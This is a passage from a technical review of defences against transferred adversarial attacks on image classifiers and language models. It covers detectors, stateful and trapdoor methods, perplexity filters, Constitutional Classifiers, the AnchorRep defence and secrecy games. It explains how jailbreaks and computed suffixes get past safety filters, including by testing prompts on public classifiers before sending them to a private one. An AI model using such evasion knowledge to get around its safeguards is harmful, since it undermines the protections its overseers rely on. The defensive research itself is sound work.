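1. Run the detector on the submitted picture and return its label if there is no alarm.
2. If there is an alarm, search all the pictures within 4/255 of the submitted one for a picture that the detector accepts, and return that picture's label.

If the attacker changed the original by at most 4/255, the search always succeeds, because the original lies within range and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different picture, but that picture is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original. The detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the answer is correct.

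Error-correcting codes can also detect more errors than they can correct. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one.

The theorem lets researchers check claims about detectors against the longer record of research on classifiers. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% against changes with a straight-line length of 2.9. If that were true, its designers could have built a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. Most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks. One detector for handwritten digits was even said to withstand changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit.

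The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection. The search in step 2 is far too slow for a real network, so a good detector could exist without a corresponding practical classifier. Tramèr doubts this because robust classifiers seem to be limited by training data rather than computing power, but his doubt rests on a judgement about current methods, not on the proof.

Detection can also cover perturbations twice as large as classification can. Among CIFAR-10 defences with mathematical guarantees, a classifier was provably correct on 39% of images for perturbations up to 4/255, and a detector reached 37% for perturbations up to 8/255. The proof also needs a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the combined size of two changes is never more than the sum of their sizes. The usual measure for patch attacks lacks this property.

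More importantly for transfer attacks, the theorem assumes that the detector handles every picture within ε, whereas a transfer attacker submits only pictures produced by attacks on public models. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that recognises those pictures and misses the rest, much as PubDef resists most transferred attacks but not white-box ones. However, each new public model or attack algorithm could produce pictures that such a detector misses.

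### Comparing inputs with earlier ones

Query-based attacks leave a trail of nearly identical inputs. A stateful detector stores past inputs and looks for this pattern.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that keeps a history of each user's submissions. A neural network turns each picture into a short list of numbers, or code, and is trained to give similar-looking pictures similar codes. The detector raises an alarm if the average distance between a new code and its nearest neighbours in the user's history is too small. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training pictures would trigger an alarm. The model's owner closes the account after an alarm, so the attacker has to keep opening new ones.

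*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses a faster comparison that doesn't depend on accounts. The system computes a small set of hashes from samples of each picture. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Two nearly identical pictures share most of their hashes, so the system can find a match by looking the codes up in a table. Blacklight detected most of the tested attacks within two to six queries, although the attacks needed thousands to succeed. When the system rejected every query it flagged, attackers who persisted never succeeded. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) also summarizes Blacklight as reducing the success of leading attacks to as little as 0%.

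Both systems need at least two similar inputs to detect an attack, but a transfer attacker may send only one. Chen and colleagues state that their method "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks", their term for attacks prepared entirely offline. Like Li and colleagues, they recommend adding ensemble adversarial training against transfer attacks, but newer attacks have overcome that defence at large budgets.

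Stateful detection can still stop a transfer attacker from retrying with the same picture. Suppose the attacker makes one version of a dog photograph for each of PubDef's 264 combinations of proxy and algorithm. Each version is within 8/255 of the original, so any two are within 16/255 of each other, and a system like Blacklight would probably match the second to the first. It would also match exact resubmissions, which attackers use against randomised targets. It would do little against a spammer who submits thousands of different pictures once each. If many honest users upload the same popular picture, their uploads will match too.

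### Trapdoors

Shan and colleagues take a different approach. They plant a weakness, called a trapdoor, in the target so that attacks on it take a recognisable form. For each label to be protected, the owner picks a faint pattern Δ, such as a few small squares of random noise. The owner then trains the model to minimise

L(T(x), y) + λ · L(T(x + Δ), y_t)

The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary pictures. The second trains it to assign the protected label y_t to any picture that contains the pattern, and λ sets the second term's weight. After training, the owner averages the internal activations that the pattern causes and records the result as a signature. The system then flags any input whose activations have a high cosine similarity to this signature.

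An attacker who follows the model's gradients towards the label y_t will usually use the trapdoor, because training has made it the easiest way to get that label. In tests with six attack algorithms on four datasets, the detector caught at least 94% of attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most about one percentage point. After a conference accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini designed two adaptive attacks that broke the basic version of the defence.

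Trapdoors can catch a transferred attack if the attacker trained the proxy on the target's outputs, because the proxy then learns the trapdoor too. Shan and colleagues detected more than 95% of attacks from such proxies. But an independent public model has not been trained on the trapdoor, so nothing steers the attack towards it. In the closest test to this case, on traffic signs, Shan and colleagues made a copy of the target and removed its trapdoor. The detector caught only 7.42% of the attacks built on this copy, barely more than the 5% of ordinary pictures that it flags by mistake.

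Shan and colleagues argue that such attacks rarely succeed anyway. Attacks made on copies with the trapdoor removed fooled the target at most 6.7% of the time, and attacks made on models that never had a trapdoor fooled it at most about 3% of the time. They suggest that learning the trapdoor changes a model enough to disrupt transfer. This would be valuable if it holds up, but the test was mild. The attacks had to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label, and the six algorithms didn't include any designed for transfer. A better test would use many public proxies and count any wrong label as a success.

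### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector can look accurate in a laboratory, where perhaps half the inputs are attacks, and still be nearly useless in a service where attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 10 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. It therefore catches 9 attacks and raises

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

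false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real.

In general, if a fraction π of inputs are attacks, and the detector catches a fraction d of them and flags a fraction f of ordinary inputs, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

In this example, half the alarms would be real only if the detector flagged about one ordinary input in 111,000. At the rates Xu and colleagues report for ImageNet, the service would get about 50,000 false alarms for 8 or 9 real ones. Even the 0.1% false-positive rate Chen and colleagues chose would produce 1,000 false alarms.

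How much this matters depends on what the service does after an alarm. Reviewing 10,000 alarms at two minutes each would take a person about 333 hours. The service may be able to tolerate a 1% rate if it only asks the user for another photograph, but not if it closes an account after every alarm.

Counting alarms per account makes detection more reliable. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest user who sends 20 pictures has about a 0.1% chance of triggering three or more alarms, while someone who sends 20 altered pictures almost certainly will. Xu and colleagues point out that detection is useful even when the attack would have failed, because it can reveal who is searching for a weakness. But an attacker who submits a single transferred picture triggers at most one alarm, which the owner cannot tell from the thousands of false ones.

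### Perplexity filters

For language models, the simplest input detector looks for text that doesn't read like language. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the i-th token a probability pᵢ based on the tokens before it, a text of n tokens has perplexity

exp[−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ]

If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50.

Computed suffixes such as those from GCG have very high perplexity. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) reports perplexities between about 5.6 and 320 for unaltered prompts from a standard set of harmful requests, and mostly above 6,000 for GCG prompts. A threshold of 1,000 would separate most of them. As with SmoothLLM, this works the same whichever model the attacker used to compute the suffix. But prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that produces readable text, ranged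 from 12 to 270, so no threshold could separate them from the unaltered prompts.

Averaging perplexity over the whole prompt can hide a short suffix. Suppose a prompt has 200 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1/20, followed by 20 strange ones, each with a probability of 1/8,000. The suffix has a perplexity of 8,000, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 34. *LatentBreak* (2025) therefore tests a filter that slides a short window along the prompt and uses the highest perplexity it finds. This filter reduced the success of GCG and three other attacks, including AutoDAN, to almost zero on open-weight models. The paper's own attack, which keeps the prompt meaningful throughout, still often succeeded.

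*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's Gemini models, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic. If attacks are as rare as in the example above, a perplexity filter on a service with many programmers would block far more code than jailbreaks.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a more recent audit, shows that these filters do little against fluent attacks. In 3,000 tests with jailbreaks that work through their meaning, the perplexity detector raised no alarms at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the jailbreaks succeeded. The audit treats this as a failure of deployment rather than design, because the detector's inventors had said that it wouldn't catch prompts written by people. The gap is serious for transfer attacks because the persona prompts that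 transfer so well are ordinary readable text.

### Classifiers on prompts and answers

A classifier can filter prompts by their meaning instead of their fluency. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system from the AI developer Anthropic that uses one classifier to check the language model's input and another to check its output. The developers write a "constitution" that describes in ordinary language what kinds of content are allowed and forbidden, and use it to generate training examples. When a new threat appears, they can revise the constitution and generate new examples. They also train the classifiers on large collections of harmless text to limit false alarms. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway. The input classifier blocks prompts designed to get around the output classifier.

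Checking the model's answer is well suited to stopping transferred jailbreaks, because a successful attack has to produce a harmful answer whatever public model or style of prompt the attacker used. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its output classifier reduces the success of many known universal jailbreaks, including GCG.

Output filtering works only if the harm is visible in the answer. When Zhao and colleagues attacked commercial vision-language models, the models gave ordinary descriptions of the wrong picture, and a filter that checks only the description cannot detect the error. Similarly, an image classifier returns only a label, which looks the same whether or not it is correct.

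A harmful answer can also look harmless by itself if the model has written it in disguised terms. The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), therefore uses "exchange classifiers" that judge each answer together with the conversation that led to it. It also adds probes, which are small classifiers that read the language model's internal activations. Probes add little computation because the language model computes those activations anyway. However, other researchers have shown that attackers can disguise activations too, so probes can also be evaded.

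The successor also saves computation by running a compute-intensive classifier only on content that a lighter one has flagged. Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of compute and flags 5% of traffic, and the second uses 20 units. The average is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per input instead of 20. Requiring both checks to flag an input also reduces false alarms. If the second check wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, and the two make their errors independently, the system blocks 0.05% of harmless inputs instead of 1%. In practice the two probably make many of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller. An attack that the first check misses never reaches the second, so the owner has to set the first check to catch nearly every attack.

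*Constitutional Classifiers++*, written by the system's developer, concludes that the system protects robustly against universal jailbreaks at a cost and false-alarm rate that a commercial service can accept. The main evidence for the 2025 version was the thousands of hours people had spent trying to break it. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) argue that time-limited testing can make a system look much more secure than it is, because attackers with more time or skill may find what the testers missed.

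### Public classifiers as proxies for private ones

A safety classifier is itself a model, so a transfer attack can target it too. An attacker can download a published classifier, such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, test prompts on it privately, and send only the ones it accepts to a service whose own classifier is secret. The two classifiers may have learned from similar examples and may make similar mistakes. If a service runs a published classifier unchanged, the attacker has white-box access to its filter, even if the language model behind the filter is private.

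The filter still makes the attack harder, because the same prompt has to pass the filter and work on the language model. Suppose a prompt prepared on public models passes the private filter 30% of the time and works on the language model 40% of the time. If the two outcomes are independent, the attack succeeds 12% of the time. Most failed attempts would also set off the filter, which gives the owner a reason to watch the account.

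McKenzie and colleagues tested such a system by protecting Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, with one classifier on its inputs and another on its outputs. The system returned an answer only if both scores were below their thresholds. The best classifier was Gemma 2, a public general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters, given only a few examples of what to flag. It did better than ShieldGemma, which Google made by training the same model specifically for this task.

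On ClearHarm, a set of requests with no legitimate use, the Gemma 2 classifier reduced the success rate of three existing attacks to 0%, but none of those attacks took the classifiers into account. An adaptive attack that did so succeeded on 71% of the requests. The attacker could tell which part of the system had blocked each query, so a service that hides this information may be somewhat safer. A transfer version of the attack, which had no access to the target system, succeeded on 33%.

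Both results came from a system whose thresholds favoured the defender. McKenzie and colleagues set them so that the system refused 15% of harmless queries, a rate they call impractically high for most uses. Loosening the thresholds to reduce these refusals would let more attacks through. However, the language model and the classifiers were small and public, so the 33% rate can't be applied directly to a large commercial system with private classifiers.

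## Making a language model's representations unlike those of public models

A filter doesn't fix the target model's weaknesses. If jailbreaks transfer because different models represent prompts in similar ways, a defender could instead retrain the target to represent them differently. In the opposite direction, Angell and colleagues trained proxies to imitate a target and found that jailbreaks transferred better.

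Wertheizer and colleagues turned the idea into a defence called AnchorRep, released as a preprint in September 2026. They assume that the attacker computes a jailbreak on a public model and never queries the target. The defender trains the target once, before deployment, without seeing any jailbreaks. The target learns to represent harmful requests differently from a second public model, the anchor, which stays fixed during training. They hope this also makes the target's representations differ from those of every other public model an attacker might use.

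### Comparing two models' representations

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' representations of the same set of prompts by checking which prompts each model represents as alike and which as different. You can't compare the representations number by number, because they are lists that may differ in length, and numbers at the same position in the two lists don't correspond.

Write a model's representations of N prompts as the N rows of a table X, and subtract each column's average from that column. The product K = XXᵀ is then an N-by-N table with one entry for each pair of prompts, and the entry is large when their representations point the same way. For two models with tables K₁ and K₂,

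CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √[tr(K₁K₁) · tr(K₂K₂)]

where tr(K₁K₂) multiplies the matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products. CKA is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose four models each represent four prompts by a single number:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
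| B | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0.33 |
| D | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

With one number per prompt, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists. For A and C it is (1 + 1 − 1 + 3)² / (4 × 12) = 16/48, or about 0.33. B's numbers all differ from A's, but B groups the prompts the same way, so their CKA is 1. D groups prompt 1 with prompt 3 instead of prompt 2, and its CKA with A is 0.

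### The training objective

Wertheizer and colleagues leave the target's original parameters alone and train a small set of extra ones, which they merge into the model at the end, so the defended model runs no slower. Training takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics card. It uses 30 harmful requests, 500 passages of ordinary text and 200 harmless requests that sound harmful, and it minimises

L = w₁·CKA + w₂·L_refuse + w₃·L_stay + w₄·L_output + w₅·L_text

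The defender sets the weights w₁ to w₅ for each model. All the representations come from the last token of the prompt, halfway through the layers.

- CKA is the similarity between the target and the anchor, usually on the harmful requests only. Minimising it drives the two models apart.
- L_refuse is minus the average cosine between the target's representation of a harmful request and the refusal direction. It gives the representations somewhere to go.
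- L_stay is the average of v‖h − h₀‖², where h₀ and h are a prompt's representations before and after training. The factor v is 5 for harmless prompts and 1 for harmful ones, so harmless prompts move least.
- L_output is the average of Σ p₀ log(p₀/p) over harmless prompts, where p₀ and p are the probabilities of each possible next token before and after training. It keeps harmless answers as they were.
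- L_text is the average of −log p over the tokens of ready-made refusals to harmful requests. It teaches refusal directly, and the defender can drop it for a model that already refuses reliably.

Repulsion alone would ruin harmless answers. A model that switched from arrangement A to arrangement D would satisfy the first term perfectly, but its later layers were trained on arrangement A and would confuse prompt 1 with prompt 3. The extra parameters also act on every prompt, so they shift the representations of harmless prompts along with those of harmful ones. Wertheizer and colleagues report that repulsion alone produces garbled text, but the run they cite for this did not use repulsion, and they give no figures for repulsion alone. The closest evidence comes from doubling w₁ on Mistral while keeping the other terms. Similarity to the anchor on harmless prompts fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and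 the model's score on a ten-point conversation test fell by 2.3 points.

### Results on five models

The test used about 2,000 prompts with GCG suffixes that Wertheizer and colleagues had computed on 20 open-weight models. An automated judge graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades by hand. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the model's refusal rate on 1,320 harmless requests that sound harmful.

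| Target | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.02% | 1.14% | +4.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.87% | 0.00% | +6.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.49% | 0.43% | −7.7 |
| Phi-3 14B | 1.34% | 0.00% | −1.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 1.14% | 0.95% | +6.2 |

None of the defended models gave garbled answers to the harmless requests. But hardly any attacks transferred to four of the five models even without the defence. On Qwen, the defence reduced the number of successful attacks from about 23 to 19. In a second test with 500 attacks on different requests, the attack success rate rose from 5.4% to 6.4% on Qwen and fell from 11.8% to 2.0% on Mistral. Vicuna may have been better off without the defence, which raised its refusal rate on another set of harmless requests from 23.6% to 36.4%.

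The figures for Llama 3 are inconsistent. Its rate with the defense is 0.43% in this count and 1.1% in the paper's main comparison. By the automated judge alone, its rate rises from 2.48% to 2.85% in one table and falls from 2.5% to 1.1% in another.

The Mistral result is much more solid. After training, no proxy's suffixes succeeded on more than 3% of requests. Even for suffixes computed on undefended Mistral itself, the success rate fell from 77% to about 2%, which matters for any owner who fine-tunes a public model.

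Defended models often showed what Wertheizer and colleagues call "hollow compliance". For example, when asked to design a machine for hacking into people's minds, Llama 3 described a fictional gadget. The researchers counted such answers as failed attacks. They overturned few of the judge's verdicts for this reason, so the low attack success rate on Mistral doesn't depend on their own judgement.

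The method needs careful tuning. When the researchers applied the repulsion one layer earlier in Llama 3, attacks succeeded 13% to 22% of the time, depending on the proxy, compared with 1% to 5% on the undefended model. A developer who adopted AnchorRep without testing it against transfer attacks could therefore make a model less safe.

### Comparison with four earlier defences

Four earlier defences also change a model's representations, though they weren't designed specifically to stop transfer. Circuit Breakers diverts the representations that lead to harmful answers. RMU was built to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes RepBend, which alters the representations behind harmful behaviour. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko and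 colleagues, 2025) describes CRL, which trains a model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless requests apart.

Wertheizer and colleagues retrained all four on Llama 3 and Mistral. "Garbled" is the share of harmless requests that drew gibberish.

| Defence | Llama 3: attack success | Garbled | Change in refusals | Mistral: attack success | Garbled | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
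| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 77.1% | −48.6 | 1.0% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| RMU | 1.0% | 0.1% | +0.1 | 33.9% | 0.4% | +0.2 |
| RepBend | 1.0% | 0.1% | +9.2 | 1.9% | 10.0% | +9.9 |
| CRL | 0.1% | 28.4% | −1.1 | 1.8% | 33.6% | +17.6 |
| AnchorRep | 1.1% | 0% | −7.7 | 1.0% | 0% | +4.1 |

The results for Circuit Breakers on Llama 3 show why the garbled column is necessary. Gibberish isn't a refusal, so counting only refusals would make this nearly unusable model look like a big improvement.

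Wertheizer and colleagues set three conditions for a good defence: at most 2% of transferred attacks succeed, no answers are garbled, and refusals rise by at most 8 points. AnchorRep was the only defence to meet all three on both Llama 3 and Mistral. But Llama 3, Phi-3 and Qwen also meet them with no defence, and RMU failed on Llama 3 only because it garbled one or two answers in 1,320. Only the Mistral results are informative, and AnchorRep clearly did best there.

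The comparison slightly favoured AnchorRep, whose final settings came from about 300 training runs, while the rival methods used their designers' published settings. CRL reduced Mistral's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 57.8% to 25.5%, roughly the score expected from guessing. Simko and colleagues report no loss of standard performance with CRL, so the published settings probably didn't suit this set-up. Unsuitable settings are a weaker explanation for Circuit Breakers' poor performance, because the version its developers released for Mistral garbled 83.1% of answers.

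The comparison also omits SmoothLLM and perplexity filters, which target the same kind of computed suffix and don't require retraining.

### Whether similarity explains the transfer

The argument for AnchorRep starts from a correlation that Wertheizer and colleagues measured between attack transfer and CKA, a measure of representational similarity, for pairs among 13 models from three families. Within a family, attacks transferred better between more similar models, with a rank correlation of +0.91. Between families, they transferred less well between more similar models, with a correlation of −0.34 for CKA and −0.30 to −0.69 for three other similarity measures.

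The negative correlation between families is awkward for AnchorRep, which targets attacks from models with a different architecture. If shared geometry drove transfer between families, more similar pairs should have shown more transfer.

The +0.91 correlation is also weaker evidence than it appears. It pools 26 pairs, 15 of them from the Mistral family. Averaged over both directions, attacks succeeded about 30% to 76% of the time in each Mistral pair and at most 19% in each of the other 11. The Mistral pairs are also extremely similar, with a CKA of 1.00 to two decimal places. If they all rank above the other 11 on both similarity and attack success, the correlation would average about +0.73 even if similarity and transfer were unrelated within every family. Wertheizer and colleagues also left out Hermes-2, a Mistral relative that resists suffixes built on its relatives. Including it lowers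 the correlation to +0.78.

A simpler explanation for both the positive and negative correlations is that some targets are easy to fool with suffixes from any model. NeuralChat, a Mistral-family model, complied with 60% to 82% of attacks regardless of which model they came from, while Llama 3 complied with at most 1%. Easy targets that closely resemble one another produce a positive correlation within families. These targets have little in common with Llama models but are fooled by their suffixes anyway, which produces a negative correlation between families.

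In a fairer comparison, which holds the target fixed and varies the proxy, near-identical representations gave the attacker almost no advantage. Against undefended Mistral, suffixes from its six relatives succeeded 36% of the time on average, compared with 34% for suffixes from the 13 models outside the family. The best of these 19 proxies was a Qwen model, at 47%.

This doesn't refute Angell and colleagues, whose evidence covers many kinds of jailbreak. GCG suffixes may transfer for other reasons, and Wertheizer and colleagues offer one. They found that a suffix computed for one request also worked on other requests 51% of the time on Mistral, but almost never on Llama 3 and Vicuna, and they call this effect "an artifact of insufficient safety training".

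### Which part of the training stops the attacks

Wertheizer and colleagues also trained a version of Mistral without repulsion by setting w₁ to zero. No transferred attack succeeded on it, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 32 points, compared with 4 for the full method. Repulsion barely changed how similar the model's representations of attacked prompts were to the anchor's. CKA on harmful requests with GCG suffixes was 0.35 with repulsion and 0.36 without. Removing L_text harmed security the most, letting 6% of transferred attacks succeed.

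The terms that teach refusal seem to stop the attacks, and repulsion seems to keep the refusals from spreading to harmless requests. Wertheizer and colleagues call repulsion the core security mechanism in one place and a "containment mechanism" in another, and the second description fits their data better.

The repulsion term may also have no effect on many training steps. With only two prompts, CKA is always 1, because subtracting the average makes the two representations exact opposites in any model. Wertheizer and colleagues report that a step typically includes one or two harmful requests, with a minimum of two for this term. On a step with exactly two, the term is constant and has no gradient. Elsewhere they report 8 to 16 prompts per step, so it's unclear how often this happens.

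A low CKA wouldn't protect a model by itself. Suppose a target represents each of the four prompts in the earlier table by two numbers, where the first is twice A's number and the second is D's number. Its CKA with A is 4/√17, or 0.97. If we halve the first number, double the second, and have the next layer undo both changes, CKA falls to 1/√17, or 0.24, but the target gives exactly the same answers as before, including to jailbreaks. Consistent with this, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks on the input can transfer without aligned representations.

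Across model families, more distant anchors worked slightly better, as the theory predicts. But in 113 runs with an anchor from the target's own family, more similar anchors gave a better defence, and even an undefended copy of the target could serve as its anchor. Wertheizer and colleagues suggest that a similar anchor provides a more useful gradient. Alternatively, retraining the target may matter more than its distance from public models.

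### Attacks that the transfer test left out

All the transferred prompts in both tests, including the roughly 2,000 in the main test, contained GCG suffixes. Neither test included readable prompts such as persona requests, which transfer well.

Wertheizer and colleagues tested readable attacks, but ran them directly against the defended models instead of transferring them from a proxy. TAP, which reframes the request, succeeded 58% of the time on Mistral and 48% on Phi-3, the same rates as before the defence. PAIR, which also rewrites prompts, fell only from 76% to 66% on Mistral. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 76% to 2% on Mistral, but only from 76% to 64% on Phi-3.

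Another attack, which changed the vectors a model converts its tokens into, succeeded 40% to 88% of the time. This is mainly a concern for models whose parameters are public, because a chatbot's users can send only text.

### Other defences that use resemblance between models

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses similarity between models to help the defender. It gives each new target the defence developed for whichever of 23 other models behaves most like it. In tests on 51 targets, this reduced attack success more than using the defence of a randomly chosen model. Its advantage over using a defence from the target's own model family was less consistent. The safeguard in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, described earlier, also relies on models sharing weaknesses.

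AnchorRep seems to be the only defence from 2026 that tries to stop transfer by pushing a target's representations away from a public model's, and no other team seems to have published a replication. Its tests used five models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 14 billion parameters, so AnchorRep's effect on current commercial systems is unknown.

### An attacker who defends the proxy too

Wertheizer and colleagues have released their code, their settings and the trained parameters for all five defended models. If a service runs one of these models unchanged, an attacker has white-box access to it. GCG succeeded 40% of the time when they computed it directly on defended Mistral, compared with about 2% for the suffixes computed on the undefended version. (The paper's main table labels the 2% as a white-box result, which the 40% contradicts.)

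An owner who trains a private version is better protected, but an attacker can train one too, from the same public parent, in half an hour with 30 harmful requests. Wertheizer and colleagues don't test such a proxy. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows the target and the anchor might get past the defence, and they leave a joint attack on both to later work. In their closest experiment, they took the better of two suffixes from two undefended proxies for each of 25 requests. None worked on defended Llama 3, but few suffixes work on undefended Llama 3 either.

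A perfect copy of defended Mistral would give the attacker the 40% success rate. A proxy trained with a different anchor or different random choices would presumably do worse, though perhaps not much worse. In image classification, DVERGE ensembles lost half their accuracy under attack when the attacker's proxies had the same training. Using two anchors reduced the success rate on Llama 3 from 1.1% to 0.6% with one pair and 0.1% with another, but an attacker can use two anchors too. The missing experiment, which would take little compute, is to train several versions of Mistral with different anchors and count how often suffixes computed on one version work on the others.

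## Whether to keep the defence secret

Attackers can download defended models as easily as undefended ones, so they can choose a proxy with the same kind of protection as the target. If matching the target this way makes attacks more effective, an owner might gain by hiding whether the target has a defence. Large experiments on image classifiers give conflicting results about when matching helps, but they all suggest that hiding whether a defence exists gives the owner very little protection.

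### Matching the proxy to the target

Fenaux and colleagues used 18 of their 181 models as proxies and the other 163 as targets. The defended models came from the RobustBench leaderboard. For each dataset, the researchers ranked these models by accuracy under white-box attack and took the lowest, middle and highest as proxies, along with several undefended models. The table gives the average share of pictures that the targets misclassified across the nine attacks. Its defended proxy is the middle-ranked model.

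| Target | No attack | Undefended proxy | Defended proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

On average, attacks built on the matching proxy did more damage to every kind of target. The difference was very large for undefended targets and modest for defended ones. The exceptions include two of the weakest attacks, which did slightly more damage to defended ImageNet targets when built on undefended proxies.

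The defended proxy's robustness seemed to matter little. Fenaux and colleagues tried ten CIFAR-10 proxies of increasing robustness, and for every attack the correlation between robustness and damage was between −0.5 and 0.5. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

Most earlier tests used only undefended proxies, and Fenaux and colleagues estimate that this understates the damage to defended targets by a factor of up to 3.73. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an undefended proxy raised the defended targets' error rate by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack from a defended proxy raised it by 17.19 points. The stronger attack reduced the targets' accuracy to 70.5%, whereas a test with only undefended proxies would have reported 83.1%. On ImageNet, such a test would have understated the damage by a factor of 2.15.

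Djilani and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. For most attacks, they compared an undefended and a defended proxy with the same architecture. Attacks built on the undefended proxies succeeded 35.19 percentage points more often against an undefended target, and attacks built on the defended proxies succeeded a little over six points more often against defended targets. Defended targets' gradients also aligned better with those of defended proxies, even when the architectures were very different, as the gradient formula of Demontis and colleagues would predict.

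A fair test of a defence therefore needs both kinds of proxy and should report the worst result. PubDef's developers did this, but many other researchers have not. According to *TransferBench*, tests of attacks that combine several proxies have similarly neglected the choice of proxies and robust targets. Djilani and colleagues found that none of the developers of the 20 highest-ranked ImageNet defences on RobustBench had examined how their defence might help an attacker.

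### Hiding the choice or announcing it

Fenaux and colleagues use two games to estimate what an owner gains from secrecy. In the first, the attacker picks an undefended or defended proxy, the owner picks an undefended or defended target, and neither knows the other's choice. They call this a Nash game, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, as in the simple PubDef game. The attacker's payoff is the share of pictures that the target gets wrong. These are the payoffs on ImageNet for VNI-FGSM, a many-step attack that uses momentum:

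| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended proxy | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended proxy | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the owner always uses a defended target, the attacker will use a defended proxy and get 36.41%. The owner can do slightly better by using an undefended target with probability q. The expected error rates are then

with an undefended proxy: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q

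with a defended proxy: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q

They are equal at q = 0.215, where the target gets 36.07% of pictures wrong whichever proxy the attacker uses.

In the second game, a Stackelberg game, the owner announces the choice first and the attacker responds. The owner announces a defended target, because an undefended one would get 58.16% wrong. The attacker uses a defended proxy, and the target gets 36.41% wrong. Announcing the defence therefore raises the error rate by 36.41 − 36.07 = 0.34 percentage points. For the same attack on CIFAR-10, announcing the defence doesn't change the error rate, because a defended target does better against either proxy and the owner has no reason to randomise.

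Fenaux and colleagues solved both games for each of the nine attacks on each dataset. Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points, and made no difference in the rest. When the attacker could choose the attack as well as the proxy, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet, or about nine of the 5,000 test pictures, and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but their second game makes the owner commit to using one kind of target every time. An owner could instead announce that the service randomly uses an undefended model for 21.5% of inputs, and keep secret only which model it draws for each input. An attacker who knew these odds would still get 36.07% from either proxy, so the owner doesn't need to hide them.

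Even this small gain from secrecy depends on the undefended models' higher clean accuracy. VNI-FGSM with a defended proxy adds 10.6 points of error to undefended ImageNet targets and 8.1 to defended ones, but the undefended targets still have a lower error rate after the attack because theirs was about four points lower before it. If the payoff counted only the errors that the attack adds, secrecy would be worth nothing in 14 of the 18 cases, and nothing on either dataset once the attacker could choose the attack.

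The secret is also easy to get around. An attacker who can submit two pictures can make one on each kind of proxy and send both, without knowing whether the target has a defence. If the owner picks a model at random for each input, an attacker can resubmit until the undefended one comes up. Djilani and colleagues tested a defence that blends the outputs of an ordinary and a robust model. It ranked second on the leaderboard under white-box attack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older models with standard adversarial training. The researchers suspect that the ordinary model made the blend vulnerable.

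### When defended proxies work on every target

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) got a different result. They adversarially trained 36 image classifiers and obtained an ordinary version of each. In the main test, they used four small architectures as proxies to build attacks on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, then tried the attacks on eight larger architectures. They used both versions of every proxy and target. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers are better for the attacker.

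| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended proxy | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Defended proxy | 26.58% | 13.16% |

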